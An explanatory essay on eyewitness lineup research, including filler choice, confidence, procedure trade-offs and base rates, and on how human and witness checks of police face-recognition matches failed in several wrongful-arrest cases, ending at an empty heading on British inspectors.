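In a photo lineup, the witness sees one suspect and, usually, five fillers, who are people the police know to be innocent. The psychologist Steven Clark treats this as a detection problem in *Blackstone and the Balance of Eyewitness Identification Evidence*. Each face matches the witness's memory to some degree, and the witness picks the best match if it seems good enough. A higher threshold for "good enough" means fewer innocent suspects are wrongly identified but more guilty ones are missed. A better memory reduces both errors, as better software does.

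An engineer can set a camera system's threshold directly, but the police can influence a witness's threshold only through what they say and how they show the photographs. The threshold also varies from one witness to the next.

In a typical experiment, volunteers watch a staged theft or robbery. Half of them then see a lineup that includes the culprit, and the other half see one that includes an innocent suspect. Clark illustrates the possible results with round numbers, for 100 witnesses in each half:

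| The witness picks | Guilty suspect in the lineup | Innocent suspect in the lineup |
|---|---|---|
| The suspect | 50 | 10 |
| A filler | 20 | 40 |
| Nobody | 30 | 50 |

Of the 60 witnesses who picked the suspect, 50 (83 per cent) were right. Witnesses picked guilty suspects five times as often as innocent ones, so the likelihood ratio is 5. Another 60 witnesses picked a filler, which is always a mistake, but a much less dangerous one.

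### Why fillers matter

When a witness picks a filler, the police know at once that the witness is wrong, and they almost never prosecute the filler. But picking an innocent suspect appears to confirm what the police already believed.

These harmless mistakes are common. *Recommendations for eyewitness identification evidence* (2020), a summary of a review by Gary Wells and five other psychologists, reports that witnesses picked a filler in 23.7 per cent of 6,734 real police lineups, compared with 27.9 per cent in laboratory studies. Witnesses to real crimes were only slightly more careful than laboratory volunteers, whom sceptics had suspected of choosing carelessly because nothing was at stake.

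Fillers also help measure errors that the police can't detect, because in a real case nobody knows for certain whether the suspect is guilty. If the lineup is fair, a witness is no more likely to pick an innocent suspect than any one of the fillers. So when a fair lineup has five fillers and an innocent suspect, witnesses should pick the suspect about once for every five times they pick a filler.

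*Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field* (Wixted and Mickes, 2025) gives results for 348 witnesses to real crimes, taken from a study with the Houston Police Department published in 2016. Of these witnesses, 114 picked the suspect, 104 picked a filler and 130 picked nobody. Assuming five fillers in each lineup, the 104 filler picks imply at most about 21 picks of innocent suspects. The true number is probably lower, since some witnesses picked a filler when the guilty person was also in the lineup. So at least about 82 per cent of the 114 suspects picked were probably guilty.

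That estimate assumes the lineups were fair. If witnesses picked innocent suspects twice as often as the average filler, 42 of the 114, more than a third, could be innocent.

### Choosing fair fillers

In 1986 a woman picked Leonard Callace out of a lineup as the man who had attacked her. She had described a white man with a full beard and reddish-blonde hair in an afro. Callace's hair was straight, but he had a full beard, and the other five men had only moustaches. He spent six years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him.

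*Unfair lineups make witnesses more likely to confuse innocent and guilty suspects* (Colloff, Wade and Strange, 2016) reports an experiment with 8,925 people. Each person watched a video of a crime by a man with a distinctive facial feature, then looked at six photographs. In some lineups the researchers added a similar feature to every face, pixelated that part of every face or covered it with a black rectangle. In others, only the suspect had the feature. People picked him more often in those lineups whether or not he was guilty, as one would expect from a lower threshold for picking someone. They were also worse at telling a guilty suspect from an innocent one, and less accurate at every level of confidence.

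The likely reason is that a feature the culprit shares with an innocent suspect can't help the witness tell them apart. If every man in the lineup has a beard, the witness can see that beards are useless and concentrate on the eyes or the hair, but if only one man has a beard, the witness may choose him because of it.

Fillers can also be too similar to the suspect. If every filler looked identical to the suspect, even a witness with a perfect memory could only guess. McKinley and Peterson (2023), in *Using objective measures to examine the effect of suspect-filler similarity*, note that official US advice is to avoid fillers who are too similar or too different, without defining either. The usual solution is to choose fillers who fit the witness's description of the culprit and let them differ in other ways.

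Choosing lineup fillers for their resemblance to the suspect can make an innocent suspect stand out. Clark gives the example of an innocent man whom the police stop near a robbed liquor store because he fits the owner's description of the robber. They then choose five fillers who look like him. He is the only one they choose for resembling the robber, so he may still be the best match to the owner's memory. According to one analysis that Clark cites, 59 per cent of known false identifications began when an innocent person came under suspicion because of his appearance. A face search also picks people for their appearance, so it creates the same problem if the police then show the result to a witness.

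In *Lineup fairness* (Carlson, Jones and colleagues, 2019), witnesses were more accurate when the fillers in a lineup matched the description of the culprit than when they resembled the suspect. An earlier pair of experiments found no difference between the two methods. Real witnesses also often give such vague descriptions that the police have to consider the suspect's appearance anyway.

### What the police control

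In 1978 Wells divided the influences on witnesses into system variables and estimator variables. The justice system controls system variables, such as the choice of lineup fillers, but can only take into account estimator variables, such as the lighting or the witness's fear.

Witnesses who had a poor view, more stress or a longer delay pick far fewer guilty suspects, but hardly any more innocent ones. Averaged over the experiments that Clark reviewed, witnesses with a good view picked 46.5 per cent of guilty suspects and 8.0 per cent of innocent ones. Under the worse conditions, the figures were 26.6 per cent and 8.5 per cent. An identification made under those conditions was therefore weaker evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 3 instead of about 6. Police can't improve the view that a witness had, but they can give the identification less weight.

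### Showing photographs together or one by one

Psychologists have argued for decades over whether the police should show witnesses all the photographs at once or one after another. Lindsay and Wells first compared the two methods in 1985, and *Relative judgment theory and the mediation of facial recognition* (McAdoo and Gronlund, 2016) gives their results. Witnesses who saw all six photographs together picked 58 per cent of guilty suspects and 43 per cent of innocent ones, while those who saw them one by one picked 50 and 17 per cent. Lindsay and Wells argued that witnesses who see everyone together choose whoever looks most like the culprit, even if the culprit isn't there. They thought a witness who sees one face at a time has to compare it with memory. Many policymakers accepted this argument.

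The main measure in these studies was the ratio of correct to false identifications, which was 1.3 for photographs shown together and 2.9 for photographs shown one by one. In 2012 Mickes, Flowe and Wixted objected that this ratio can't show which procedure is better, because it also rises when witnesses simply become more cautious. They proposed comparing ROC curves instead. Wixted and Mickes repeated the argument with Scott Gronlund in *Evaluating Eyewitness Identification Procedures Using Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis*.

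A laboratory experiment with 6,230 people, which Wixted and Mickes reanalysed in 2025, shows how much caution matters. Each person rated how sure they were, so researchers can count only the confident identifications and then add the less confident ones. The table gives the share of guilty suspects picked, the estimated share of innocent suspects picked, and the ratio between them.

| Identifications counted | All together | One by one |
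|---|---|---|
| High confidence only | 29.8% / 0.6% (48 to 1) | 24.5% / 1.0% (24 to 1) |
| High and medium | 45.5% / 2.1% (22 to 1) | 40.4% / 3.0% (13 to 1) |
| All | 64.4% / 6.7% (10 to 1) | 55.8% / 7.0% (8 to 1) |

In the first column the ratio falls from 48 to 10 although the witnesses, photographs and procedure are the same, so a procedure that only made witnesses more cautious would look like an improvement. At equal confidence, witnesses who saw the photographs together picked more of the guilty suspects and fewer of the innocent ones in every row. The Houston data also favoured showing the photographs together. Wixted and Mickes say the same of every significant difference found in laboratory studies using ROC curves.

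James Lampinen, Andrew Smith and Wells reply in *Four utilities in eyewitness identification practice* (2018) that a better ROC curve isn't enough to show which procedure police should use. What a police force gains from a procedure depends on where its witnesses fall on the curve, how many suspects are guilty, and the value of all four outcomes. They distinguish four ways to measure the gain: over all identifications, over the confident ones only, as an average across the whole curve, or at the ideal threshold. When one procedure produces both more correct and more false identifications than another, they argue, ROC curves almost never show which is better in practice.

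The figures above can illustrate both positions. Suppose a police force holds 1,000 lineups in which only 100 suspects are guilty, and treats a false identification as ten times worse than a missed one.

| Procedure | Guilty suspects picked | Innocent suspects picked | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All together, counting every identification | 64 | 61 | 643 |
| One by one, counting only high confidence | 24 | 9 | 169 |
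| All together, counting only high confidence | 30 | 6 | 127 |

Showing photographs one by one has a lower curve than showing them together, but it would do much less harm if it made witnesses choose only when they were very sure, while witnesses who saw the photographs together chose freely. Lampinen and his colleagues worry about this kind of case. *ROC Analysis in Theory and Practice* (2017), a reply to an earlier paper by Lampinen, answers that the best available point will generally be on the higher curve, as the third row illustrates. A police force that wants caution can show the photographs together and disregard unsure witnesses.

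Much of the disagreement is therefore about what police and courts do with an unsure identification. If they treat it like any other, the outcome depends on how sure a witness needs to be before choosing someone, and showing photographs together or one at a time could be better depending on how often the suspect is guilty. If they record the witness's confidence and discount unsure answers, recent evidence suggests that showing photographs together is better. The National Academies' *Identifying the Culprit* (2014) called the question unresolved, but larger studies since then have strengthened the case for showing them together.

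With no lineups at all, though, the harm in this example would be 100 missed offenders, which is less than in any of the three rows. When so few suspects are guilty, even a confident identification isn't strong enough evidence to act on at a cost ratio of 10.

### What reforms cost

Clark's 2012 review, *Costs and Benefits of Eyewitness Identification Reform*, found that, with one exception, every change that reduced false identifications also reduced correct ones. This contradicted reformers' long-standing claim that better procedures protect innocent suspects with little or no loss of correct identifications. In a later talk with the same title, Clark gave average rates for the main reforms. The last two columns, calculated from these rates, show how many guilty suspects witnesses fail to pick for each innocent suspect spared.

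| Reform | Guilty suspects picked | Innocent suspects picked | Guilty lost per innocent spared, if 35% of suspects are guilty | The same, if 80% are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the witness that the culprit may not be there | 59% → 50% | 15% → 9% | 0.8 | 6.0 |
| Show photographs one by one | 54% → 43% | 15% → 9% | 1.0 | 7.3 |
| Reduce the officer's influence | 58% → 45% | 21% → 11% | 0.7 | 5.2 |
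| Use fillers who look more like the suspect | 67% → 59% | 31% → 16% | 0.3 | 2.1 |

Under the cost rule, a police force should adopt a reform if it considers a false identification worse than a missed one by a factor larger than the number in the table. Someone who applies Blackstone's ratio, and so considers a false identification ten times as bad as a missed one, should support every reform here unless at least about 85 per cent of suspects are guilty.

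The reforms also work in different ways. Clark measured how well witnesses separated guilty from innocent suspects. The warning and the one-by-one method barely changed this ability, so they mainly raised the witness's threshold for identifying someone. More similar fillers improved it considerably, which is why they reduced correct identifications the least.

Wells, Nancy Steblay and Jennifer Dysart object that the correct identifications lost under the new procedures weren't worth having. They think the old procedures produced extra correct identifications through suggestion, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Wrongful Convictions Can Be Reduced Through Science, But Tradeoffs Exist*. Other critics attribute some of these identifications to lucky guesses. Clark (2012), in *Eyewitness Identification Reform*, rejects the argument and says that policymakers haven't given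 the losses enough weight.

McAdoo and Gronlund tested whether correct choices of the closest match are just lucky guesses by asking people to rank faces by how likely they were to have seen each one before. The rankings fitted a theory in which people still have some useful memory of a face they don't clearly recognise, so choosing the closest match isn't random guessing.

If an officer steers a witness towards the suspect, the identification partly reflects the officer's existing suspicion, and a jury that treats it as independent evidence counts that suspicion twice. In an experiment by Clark and colleagues, officers trained to steer witnesses raised the identification rate from 36 to 78 per cent for guilty suspects and from 14 to 36 per cent for innocent ones. Steering produced many more correct identifications but made each identification slightly weaker evidence of guilt, lowering the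 likelihood ratio from 2.6 to 2.2.

The standard way to keep officers from steering witnesses is a blind lineup, in which the officer in charge doesn't know who the suspect is. Clark agrees that this is a sensible precaution but thinks the evidence for it is thin, since one of the main experiments had only 14 to 16 people in each group. Still, the case for blind lineups doesn't rest entirely on the experiments, because an officer can't reveal who the suspect is if he doesn't know.

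### Confidence as a score

A witness who says "I'm positive" gives the police something like a high similarity score. Psychologists used to tell courts that confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. In 2017 Wixted and Wells, who disagree about much else, reviewed the evidence together and concluded that a confident witness is usually right, provided the police run the lineup properly and ask at once. The Houston witnesses rated their own confidence, and their filler picks show how quickly accuracy falls:

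| Confidence | Picked the suspect | Picked a filler | Innocent suspects picked, at most | Suspect picks that are correct, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 71 | 17 | 3.4 | 95% |
| Medium | 28 | 33 | 6.6 | 76% |
| Low | 15 | 54 | 10.8 | 28% |

As before, the fourth column divides the number of filler picks by five. These numbers are small, and the bounds are rough. A statistical model of the same data estimated the accuracy of high-confidence identifications at about 97 per cent, according to the Psychonomic Society's *Psychological science can now tell us how many innocent suspects are in police lineups*.

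Eyewitness confidence can predict accuracy when the lineup has one suspect and fair fillers, the witness is warned that the culprit may be absent, the officer running the lineup doesn't know who the suspect is, and the witness states their confidence immediately after choosing. This applies only to the first lineup in which the witness sees the suspect. The Association for Psychological Science's *Eyewitness Confidence Can Predict Accuracy of Identifications, Researchers Find* says that courts have often let witnesses state their confidence at trial, after repeated lineups, coaching or praise from an officer had inflated it.

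Critics accept these conditions but say they aren't enough. *Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration* (Moore, Zwemer and colleagues, 2025) lists studies in which very confident witnesses were right less than 95 per cent of the time. Some had seen the culprit from a distance, and others were bad at recognising faces or slow to decide. In one study, confident children aged four to six were right 87 per cent of the time, against 97 per cent for those aged ten and over. The researchers also showed 1,055 children and adults a theft in a virtual reality headset, with the thieves in view for either six or 34 seconds. People remembered the thieves poorly in both cases, and high confidence didn't reliably mean high accuracy. Too few adults were highly confident to plot a curve for them.

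Wixted and Mickes answer that in bad conditions few witnesses say they are certain, and those few are still mostly right. In the experiment with 6,230 people, this was true even of some who had watched from a simulated 210 feet. Wixted and Mickes concede that nobody knows whether it holds in more extreme conditions. Part of the dispute is over whether 87 per cent counts as high accuracy, which depends on what the police intend to do next. It is high enough to continue an investigation, but too low for an arrest at a cost ratio of 10.

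### Faces of another race

Most people are worse at recognising faces of other races than faces of their own. In 2001 Christian Meissner and John Brigham combined the results of 39 papers with nearly 5,000 participants. People were 1.4 times as likely to recognise a face they had seen before if it was of their own race, and 1.56 times as likely to mistake a new face for one they had seen if it was of another race.

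If both figures applied to lineups, the likelihood ratio of an identification across races would be less than half that of one within the same race. Clark's illustrative ratio of 5 would fall to about 2.3. If half of all suspects are guilty, the chance that an identified suspect is guilty would drop from 83 to 70 per cent. This is a rough guide, because most of the studies tested memory for a series of faces and didn't use lineups.

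Witnesses identifying someone of another race are more likely both to pick an innocent person and to miss the culprit, so asking them to be more cautious can't fix the problem. It makes sense to treat a cross-race identification as weaker evidence, just as police should give less weight to a match score for a group on which their software is less accurate.

### Evidence before the lineup

In *Recommendations for Lineups and Photospreads* (1998), written for the American Psychology-Law Society, Wells, Small and colleagues recommended blind lineups, a warning that the culprit may be absent, fillers who fit the witness's description, and an immediate record of the witness's confidence. The 2020 review by Wells and colleagues kept these four rules and added five more. It recommended that police have evidence that a particular person committed the crime before putting that person in a lineup,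 interview the witness before the lineup, record the whole procedure on video, avoid showing a suspect alone where possible, and never test the same witness twice on the same suspect.

The reason for the last rule is the base rate. Even an excellent witness produces many false identifications if the police fill lineups with people they suspect on a hunch. The next table uses the results for all 6,230 people in the laboratory experiment to show how often a suspect whom a witness picks is guilty:

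| Share of suspects who are guilty | High confidence | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 90% | 79% |
| 35% | 95% | 83% | 68% |
| 10% | 78% | 51% | 30% |
| 1% | 25% | 9% | 4% |

If only one suspect in 100 were guilty, witnesses who were certain would be wrong three times out of four, even in perfectly fair lineups. Detectives and juries are unlikely to discount an identification that heavily, because it feels like direct evidence.

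The 35 per cent in the second row is an estimate for Houston. Wixted and Mickes compared how often witnesses picked suspects and fillers at each level of confidence, and their model implied that 65 per cent of the suspects were innocent. *Estimating the proportion of guilty suspects and posterior probability of guilt* (Cohen, Starns and colleagues, 2020) tested the method on 10,137 decisions from 13 experiments in which the true share of guilty suspects was known. The method worked well for fair lineups but failed when the suspect stood out. Houston's lineups used fillers who fitted the description, and Wixted and Mickes found little sign in further analyses that unfair lineups had distorted the result. The figure applies to one city, and other forces may have more or less evidence before they hold a lineup.

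If police must have evidence before they hold a lineup, they lose some correct identifications. If a force holds 1,000 lineups on hunches and 100 of the suspects are guilty, witnesses like those in the experiment would pick about 59 guilty suspects and 62 innocent ones. Under an evidence requirement, the police would have to find those 59 in some other way. But an identification in a lineup held on a hunch is slightly more likely to be wrong than right, so it would give them little help in deciding which suspects to pursue.

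Clark notes that Wells has argued both for raising the share of suspects who are guilty and for more cautious procedures, such as showing photographs one by one. If the first reform succeeds, the second loses more correct identifications for each innocent suspect it spares. When 80 per cent of suspects are guilty, the one-by-one method loses about seven.

Officers who find a suspect minutes after a crime sometimes show him to the witness on his own, which is called a showup. A showup has no fillers, so every wrong choice falls on the suspect. A lineup is generally better than a showup held after the same delay, but arranging one may take a day. In one experiment that Clark describes, witnesses at an immediate showup picked 70 per cent of guilty and 18 per cent of innocent suspects, while those who saw a lineup the next day picked 32 and 14 per cent. The immediate showup gave slightly better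 evidence, so a strict ban on showups would be a mistake. *Predicting accuracy in eyewitness showups* (Mickes, Amendola and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory study of 229 people in which identifications at live showups were more likely to be correct when the witness was both quick and confident.

Neil Brewer, who co-wrote the 2020 review, expects that following all nine rules would greatly improve lineups but thinks the error rate would still be unacceptable, according to *Questions loom over the future of police lineups* (2020).

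### Three practices for AI alerts

An officer checking a face match is like a witness at a showup, because he sees one candidate and no fillers. If he wrongly confirms the match, the check doesn't reveal the error. The same is true when a detective chooses a name from a candidate list. The list resembles a lineup, but it has no fillers whom the police know to be innocent, so they can't tell from the choice alone that it is wrong.

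Police forces could test reviewers by planting false matches. The system would occasionally show a reviewer photographs of two different people and record whether he confirmed the match. Forensic laboratories already do something similar. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* (Albright, Baltimore and colleagues, 2023) describes how the Houston Forensic Science Center slips made-up evidence with a known answer into its examiners' work, and how hard it is to make that evidence look real.

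The results would show how much the human check improves accuracy. In the invented crowd of a million people, a threshold of 0.60 gave 90 correct alerts and about 100 false ones. Suppose reviewers confirm 90 per cent of true matches. About 98 per cent of the alerts they pass on will be correct if they also confirm 2 per cent of planted false matches, but only 73 per cent will be if they confirm 30 per cent of them. At present a force could be in either situation without knowing it. If reviewers made no mistakes on about 300 planted pairs, the force could be 95 per cent confident that they confirm fewer than 1 per cent of false matches.

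The planted faces have to be as hard to reject as real false alerts, for the same reason that fillers have to resemble the culprit. Software makes its mistakes on lookalikes, so a random stranger would be too easy to reject. The force should also remove planted pairs before they reach officers on the street, because a test must never lead to someone being stopped.

The second practice is blind checking. The reviewer should see the two images without the similarity score, the alleged crime or a colleague's opinion. Albright and colleagues warn that a fingerprint examiner who has seen photographs of a mutilated victim may unconsciously need less similarity to declare a match. Background information can make decisions more accurate, as some forensic examiners argue, but then the same information counts twice when a detective adds the examiner's opinion to the rest of the case. It is better for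 one person to judge the images and another to combine that judgement with the other evidence. Planted pairs also help, because a reviewer who knows that some pairs are false has a reason to look carefully at each one.

The reviewer should record how sure he is immediately, before anyone tells him what happened next. A scale of low, medium and high is enough if the force later counts how often each answer was right, on planted pairs as well as real ones. The reviewer should not change his answer later, because an officer who confirmed a match with low confidence may feel certain after an arrest without having learned anything new about the face.

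## When officers and witnesses check an AI match

The case for a low threshold depends on the people who check the results. The British government's guide *Police use of facial recognition* describes the software as suggesting possible matches, and under the Home Office's *Police use of Facial Recognition* (2023), officers should weigh all the evidence and make further enquiries after a match. This protects people only if the checkers are good at spotting the particular mistakes that face search makes, which are the hardest to spot.

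### Why a second look at the same face adds so little

Suppose one person in 100,000 looks enough like a certain robber to fool somebody who saw him. If a tip or a number plate leads detectives to an innocent man, he is very unlikely to be one of these doubles. But a database of ten million people contains about 100 of them, and a face search picks them out. If the robber isn't in the database, the man at the top of the list is almost certainly a double. An officer who compares his picture with the robber's will see a strong resemblance, because the search selected him for it, and so will a witness who sees his photograph.

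In an invented example, a witness picks the culprit 60 per cent of the time and an ordinary innocent suspect 5 per cent of the time, so her choice has a likelihood ratio of 60 ÷ 5 = 12. If detectives were already 50 per cent sure of their suspect, her choice raises their confidence to 92 per cent. But if she picks innocent look-alikes 30 per cent of the time, the ratio for a look-alike suspect is only 2, and the same choice raises their confidence from 50 to 67 per cent.

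| Innocent suspects whom the witness picks | Likelihood ratio | Starting from 50% | Starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (ordinary people) | 12 | 92% | 75% |
| 30% (look-alikes) | 2 | 67% | 33% |

At a cost ratio of 5, which requires a probability above 83 per cent, an arrest passes in only one of the four cases. Written out, the calculation is

odds after the choice = odds after the match × P(picks him, if he is the culprit) ÷ P(picks him, if he is an innocent man the search found)

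The mistake is easy to make because the last term looks like an ordinary fact about witnesses. Researchers can measure how often witnesses pick innocent suspects, but the rate is too low for suspects found by a face search if the suspects in the study were found some other way.

Adding more checkers may not help much. Suppose three in ten innocent candidates look so much like the culprit that every checker confirms them, and no checker confirms the other seven. The first checker removes those seven, and the second and third remove none. The case file would still record that an analyst, a detective and a witness all identified the same man. Real checkers don't agree this perfectly, so a second one usually removes a few more errors, but far fewer than the first.

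Larger databases and better software also make the remaining errors harder for a person to notice, because the wrong faces the software still returns look more like the person being searched for.

Police could recover some of the lost information by using the software to choose a lineup's fillers as well as its suspect. The fillers would be people who score almost as high as the suspect against the crime scene image but could not have committed the crime, for example because they were in prison at the time. An innocent suspect would then no longer be the only lookalike in the lineup. If witnesses chose somebody from such a lineup 36 per cent of the time when the culprit was absent, they would pick the innocent suspect about 6 per cent of the time. Even if they picked only 45 per cent of culprits, a witness's choice of the suspect would have a likelihood ratio of 7.5 and would raise a 50 per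 cent probability of guilt to 88 per cent.

### Experiments on people who check the software

In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), David White and colleagues tested people on real candidate lists from software that screened Australian passport applications for fraud. Participants had to find the applicant among similar faces. They made errors on more than half of the lists for adults and more than 60 per cent of the lists for children. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students. Specialist facial examiners did better by 20 percentage points, which is a strong argument for training, but they still made many mistakes.

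Those people weren't told which of the difficult faces to choose, but in practice a checker often knows what the software or a colleague has concluded, which creates a second kind of dependence. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020), Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin asked 376 volunteers to rate how alike pairs of faces were. Some saw a label with an earlier decision on whether the pair matched. The labels moved people's ratings by a full step on the scale, and it made no difference whether the decision supposedly came from a computer or a human.

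The volunteers who saw labels were just as good as the others at telling matching pairs from non-matching ones. They had only changed how much similarity they required, so a "match" label in effect lowers the checker's threshold. Suppose a reviewer confirms 90 per cent of true matches and 10 per cent of false ones without a label, and 95 per cent and 25 per cent with one. If half the candidates are true matches, 90 per cent of the reviewer's confirmations are correct without the label, but only 79 per cent are correct with it.

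A more recent experiment by the psychologist Adele Quigley-McBride and colleagues was closer to police work. About 150 people compared a picture of a culprit with three faces that a search had supposedly found. The researchers randomly assigned each face a confidence score or some biographical detail. People tended to think the face with the high score or an incriminating detail looked most like the culprit, and they misidentified that person most often. This information had changed what they thought they saw, so asking them to look again would probably not have helped much. The volunteers were not trained examiners, and nobody faced arrest, but in a real case the checker also knows there is a crime to solve.

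Carragher and Hancock tested the defence of low thresholds more directly in *Simulated automated facial recognition systems as decision-aids in forensic face matching tasks* (2023). In five experiments, people decided whether two photographs showed the same person after seeing the decision of a system that was right more than 90 per cent of the time. The system's help made them more accurate, but they still did worse than the system alone. They overruled many of its correct decisions and often failed to correct its errors, even on pairs that more than 89 per cent of unaided people judged correctly.

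This doesn't mean that police should stop having a person check matches. Carragher and Hancock's software was nearly always right, whereas the top name on a candidate list is often wrong because the culprit isn't in the database. A detective can also find evidence that isn't in either photograph. But the people in the study did badly at catching the software's mistakes by eye, even when the mistakes were easy to spot.

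People and software work well together when they judge separately. A team led by P. Jonathon Phillips found in 2018 that averaging the ratings of one facial examiner and the best algorithm gave better results than averaging those of two examiners. The examiners rated the pairs of faces without seeing the algorithm's scores. Their mistakes differed from the software's, so averaging cancelled some of them out. That can't happen if the examiner starts from the software's answer.

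### Software compared with eyewitnesses

A witness's choice might correct a bad match if witnesses were much better than software at recognising culprits. *Application of artificial intelligence to eyewitness identification* (Kleider-Offutt, Stevens and colleagues, 2024) compared the two. The 237 participants watched six surveillance videos of real robberies, break-ins and purse snatchings that showed the culprit's face for 8.5 seconds on average. Two culprits were White, two Black and two Hispanic, and one video in each pair was clearer than the other. After about 75 seconds of an unrelated task, each participant saw a six-photo lineup that contained either the culprit or an innocent person who resembled him. FaceNet, an open-source program, compared a still from each video with the same photographs.

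The software separated culprits from innocent people better than the witnesses did, regardless of the clarity of the video or the race of the culprit. Its matches with the highest similarity scores were correct. The witnesses did worse when the video was unclear.

The software had an easier task because it could use the culprit's picture, while the witnesses relied on memory. It also made only a few dozen comparisons, using six videos, which is too few to show how often it would go wrong over thousands of cases. The innocent suspects also did not look very much like the culprits. Volunteers had rated the resemblance of the faces from 0 to 100, and the averages ran from about 17 to 35. A search of millions of photographs would find much closer lookalikes.

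Kleider-Offutt and colleagues suggest that such systems could help police find suspects and construct lineups. The result supports using software to find names, but it also suggests that witnesses are a poor check on the software because they judge faces less accurately. A witness is most useful for details the camera missed, such as the culprit's height, voice or build, and police lose those details if they only ask her to choose a photograph.

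Poor images make face matching less reliable in ways that accuracy tests can hide. In *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025) searched a database of 167 computer-generated faces using 167 others, half of which had no counterpart in the database. They blurred, darkened, turned and shrank the search images and repeated the test 256 times. Missed matches became much more common as the images got worse. False matches were most common near the original quality and mostly declined as images got worse, though low contrast and excessive brightness also produced many. Error rates were highest for Black women.

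In that test, a poor image usually produced no match because its scores fell below a fixed threshold. When detectives search without a threshold, a blurry image can still return an innocent person, and the officer comparing the faces has less detail to rule him out. The Florida database that police searched in Robert Dillon's case also has about 230,000 times as many images as the test database.

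### Wrongful arrests and the checks that came before them

In the best-known American cases, somebody did check the match. Often the check was another look at the face.

In 2019 a man who had shown police a fake driving licence at a hotel in Woodbridge, New Jersey, escaped by car. A face recognition search on the licence photograph led to Nijeer Parks. A detective compared the photograph with Parks's state identity card and judged that they showed the same man. An employee of the car hire company then confirmed that the licence showed the customer the police were looking for. Parks spent ten days in jail. The employee's check was useful for linking the fugitive to the licence, but it did not test whether the man in the photograph was Parks.

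Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, spent more than five months in jail after a face search produced her name. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, were looking for a woman who had used false identification to take money from banks. A detective looked at Lipps's driving licence and social media pictures and wrote that her features, build and hair resembled those of the woman on camera. Officers arrested her at home in July 2025, and nobody from Fargo had called her beforehand.

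Alain Vizcay Osorio was also arrested after a face match, in Kentucky in 2024, on suspicion of passing a fraudulent cheque. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), his complaint alleges that Florence police detective Ryan Kilmer did not adequately investigate or verify the identification. Florence's policy treats a match as a lead that can't establish identity. Kilmer denies wrongdoing.

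Showing the match to a witness failed as a safeguard in two Detroit cases. In the first, someone stole watches from a shop in 2018. A search on a blurred still from the shop's video returned over 200 photographs and ranked an old licence picture of Robert Williams ninth. The analyst judged him the best match. A detective then put his picture in a photo lineup for a security contractor, who picked him. She had seen the thief only on the same video, so her choice was another opinion about the same few seconds of footage, although it looked like an eyewitness identification. Police arrested Williams in front of his family in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours.

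The carjacking victim who identified Porcha Woodruff had met the culprits. Police used facial recognition to search for a woman seen on petrol station video, found Woodruff's 2015 mugshot and put it in a lineup, where the victim picked it. Woodruff was eight months pregnant when officers arrested her in February 2023, and nobody had described a pregnant suspect. The victim couldn't have seen that she was pregnant from an eight-year-old photograph of her face. Police held her for about 11 hours.

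New York police made a similar mistake in 2025. After a face search, a woman who had reported a man for exposing himself picked Trevis Williams out of a lineup, though he was about eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had described. Her description was the best check the police had on the match, and they had it before the lineup.

In Florida, Robert Dillon told the officers arresting him that he had been far from Jacksonville Beach at the time of the crime. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports that the software match was the key evidence police used against this alibi. The police should have used the alibi to test the match. In *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, McConvey (2026) writes that the general failure there was treating candidate results, which were only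 leads, as grounds for arrest.

Evidence that had nothing to do with the face existed in all of these cases:

| Person arrested | Evidence that did not depend on the face |
|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks | A record of a money transfer he made about 30 miles away |
| Robert Williams | A video he had posted while driving home from work at the time |
| Porcha Woodruff | Her pregnancy |
| Alain Vizcay Osorio | Proof that he wasn't at the bank when the cheque was presented |
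| Robert Dillon | His being over 300 miles away |
| Trevis Williams | His height and weight, and location data from his phone |
| Angela Lipps | Bank records showing her in Tennessee |

Such evidence is much more informative than another comparison of photographs. In the earlier example, the probability that the suspect is guilty is 67 per cent after a witness has picked him. Suppose that detectives can find a record placing an innocent man elsewhere half the time, and that such a record turns up for only 1 per cent of guilty men, perhaps because someone else had their phone. If detectives find one, the probability that he is guilty falls to about 4 per cent. If they look and find nothing, it rises to about 80 per cent. Either result is worth having before an arrest, and requesting the record is usually a smaller burden than a night in jail is for the person arrested. Asking him where he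 was would often show detectives which record to request, though police may have good reason not to warn a suspect who could run or destroy evidence.

The fifteen arrests listed in Dillon's complaint are the latest count. Cuellar and colleagues note that in early 2025 the Innocence Project counted at least seven people misidentified by face recognition, six of them Black. Some older arrests became public only recently, and the two lists may use different criteria, so the higher figure doesn't show that errors doubled in little over a year. Both counts also over-represent people with a good alibi, because someone who was asleep at home during the crime may not be able to prove that the match was wrong. The counts leave out cases in which an officer checked a wrong match and discarded it, so they can't show how often checks fail.

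### The Kentucky ruling

On 6 November 2026 S. Chad Meredith, the federal judge in Osorio's case, refused to dismiss the lawsuit. He held that the Constitution forbids an arrest based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that a person committed a crime. He also refused, at this stage, to grant the detective qualified immunity, which shields officials from lawsuits unless they broke clearly established law. Kilmer had argued that Osorio hadn't shown any such violation.

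ID Tech reports that the judge saw good reason to think nobody would have issued the arrest warrant if the detective had fully explained how he identified Osorio. A judge reviewing a warrant application also checks the match, but can discount it only if told that software produced the name. A judge told only that an investigator identified the suspect may treat the identification as independent evidence.

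The ruling lets the case continue without deciding whether Osorio's allegations are true, and other courts don't have to follow it. Its practical effect will depend heavily on how courts interpret "uncorroborated". If a detective's glance at two photographs counts as corroboration, nearly every arrest in the table would satisfy the rule. Courts could reasonably ask for evidence that would still point to the suspect if the face match had never happened. A witness's choice from a lineup that the police built around the match wouldn't meet that test.

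Detroit has adopted a similar rule. In its 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, the city agreed that police may not arrest someone solely because of a face search, or because of a photo lineup that directly follows one. Police need other evidence linking the person to the crime before they hold the lineup. They will miss some real offenders under this rule, mostly when video is the only evidence, but it is the right choice if a wrongful arrest is considered much worse than a missed offender. Police can still use the search for its most valuable purpose, deciding whose movements to look into.

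### What the British inspectors found

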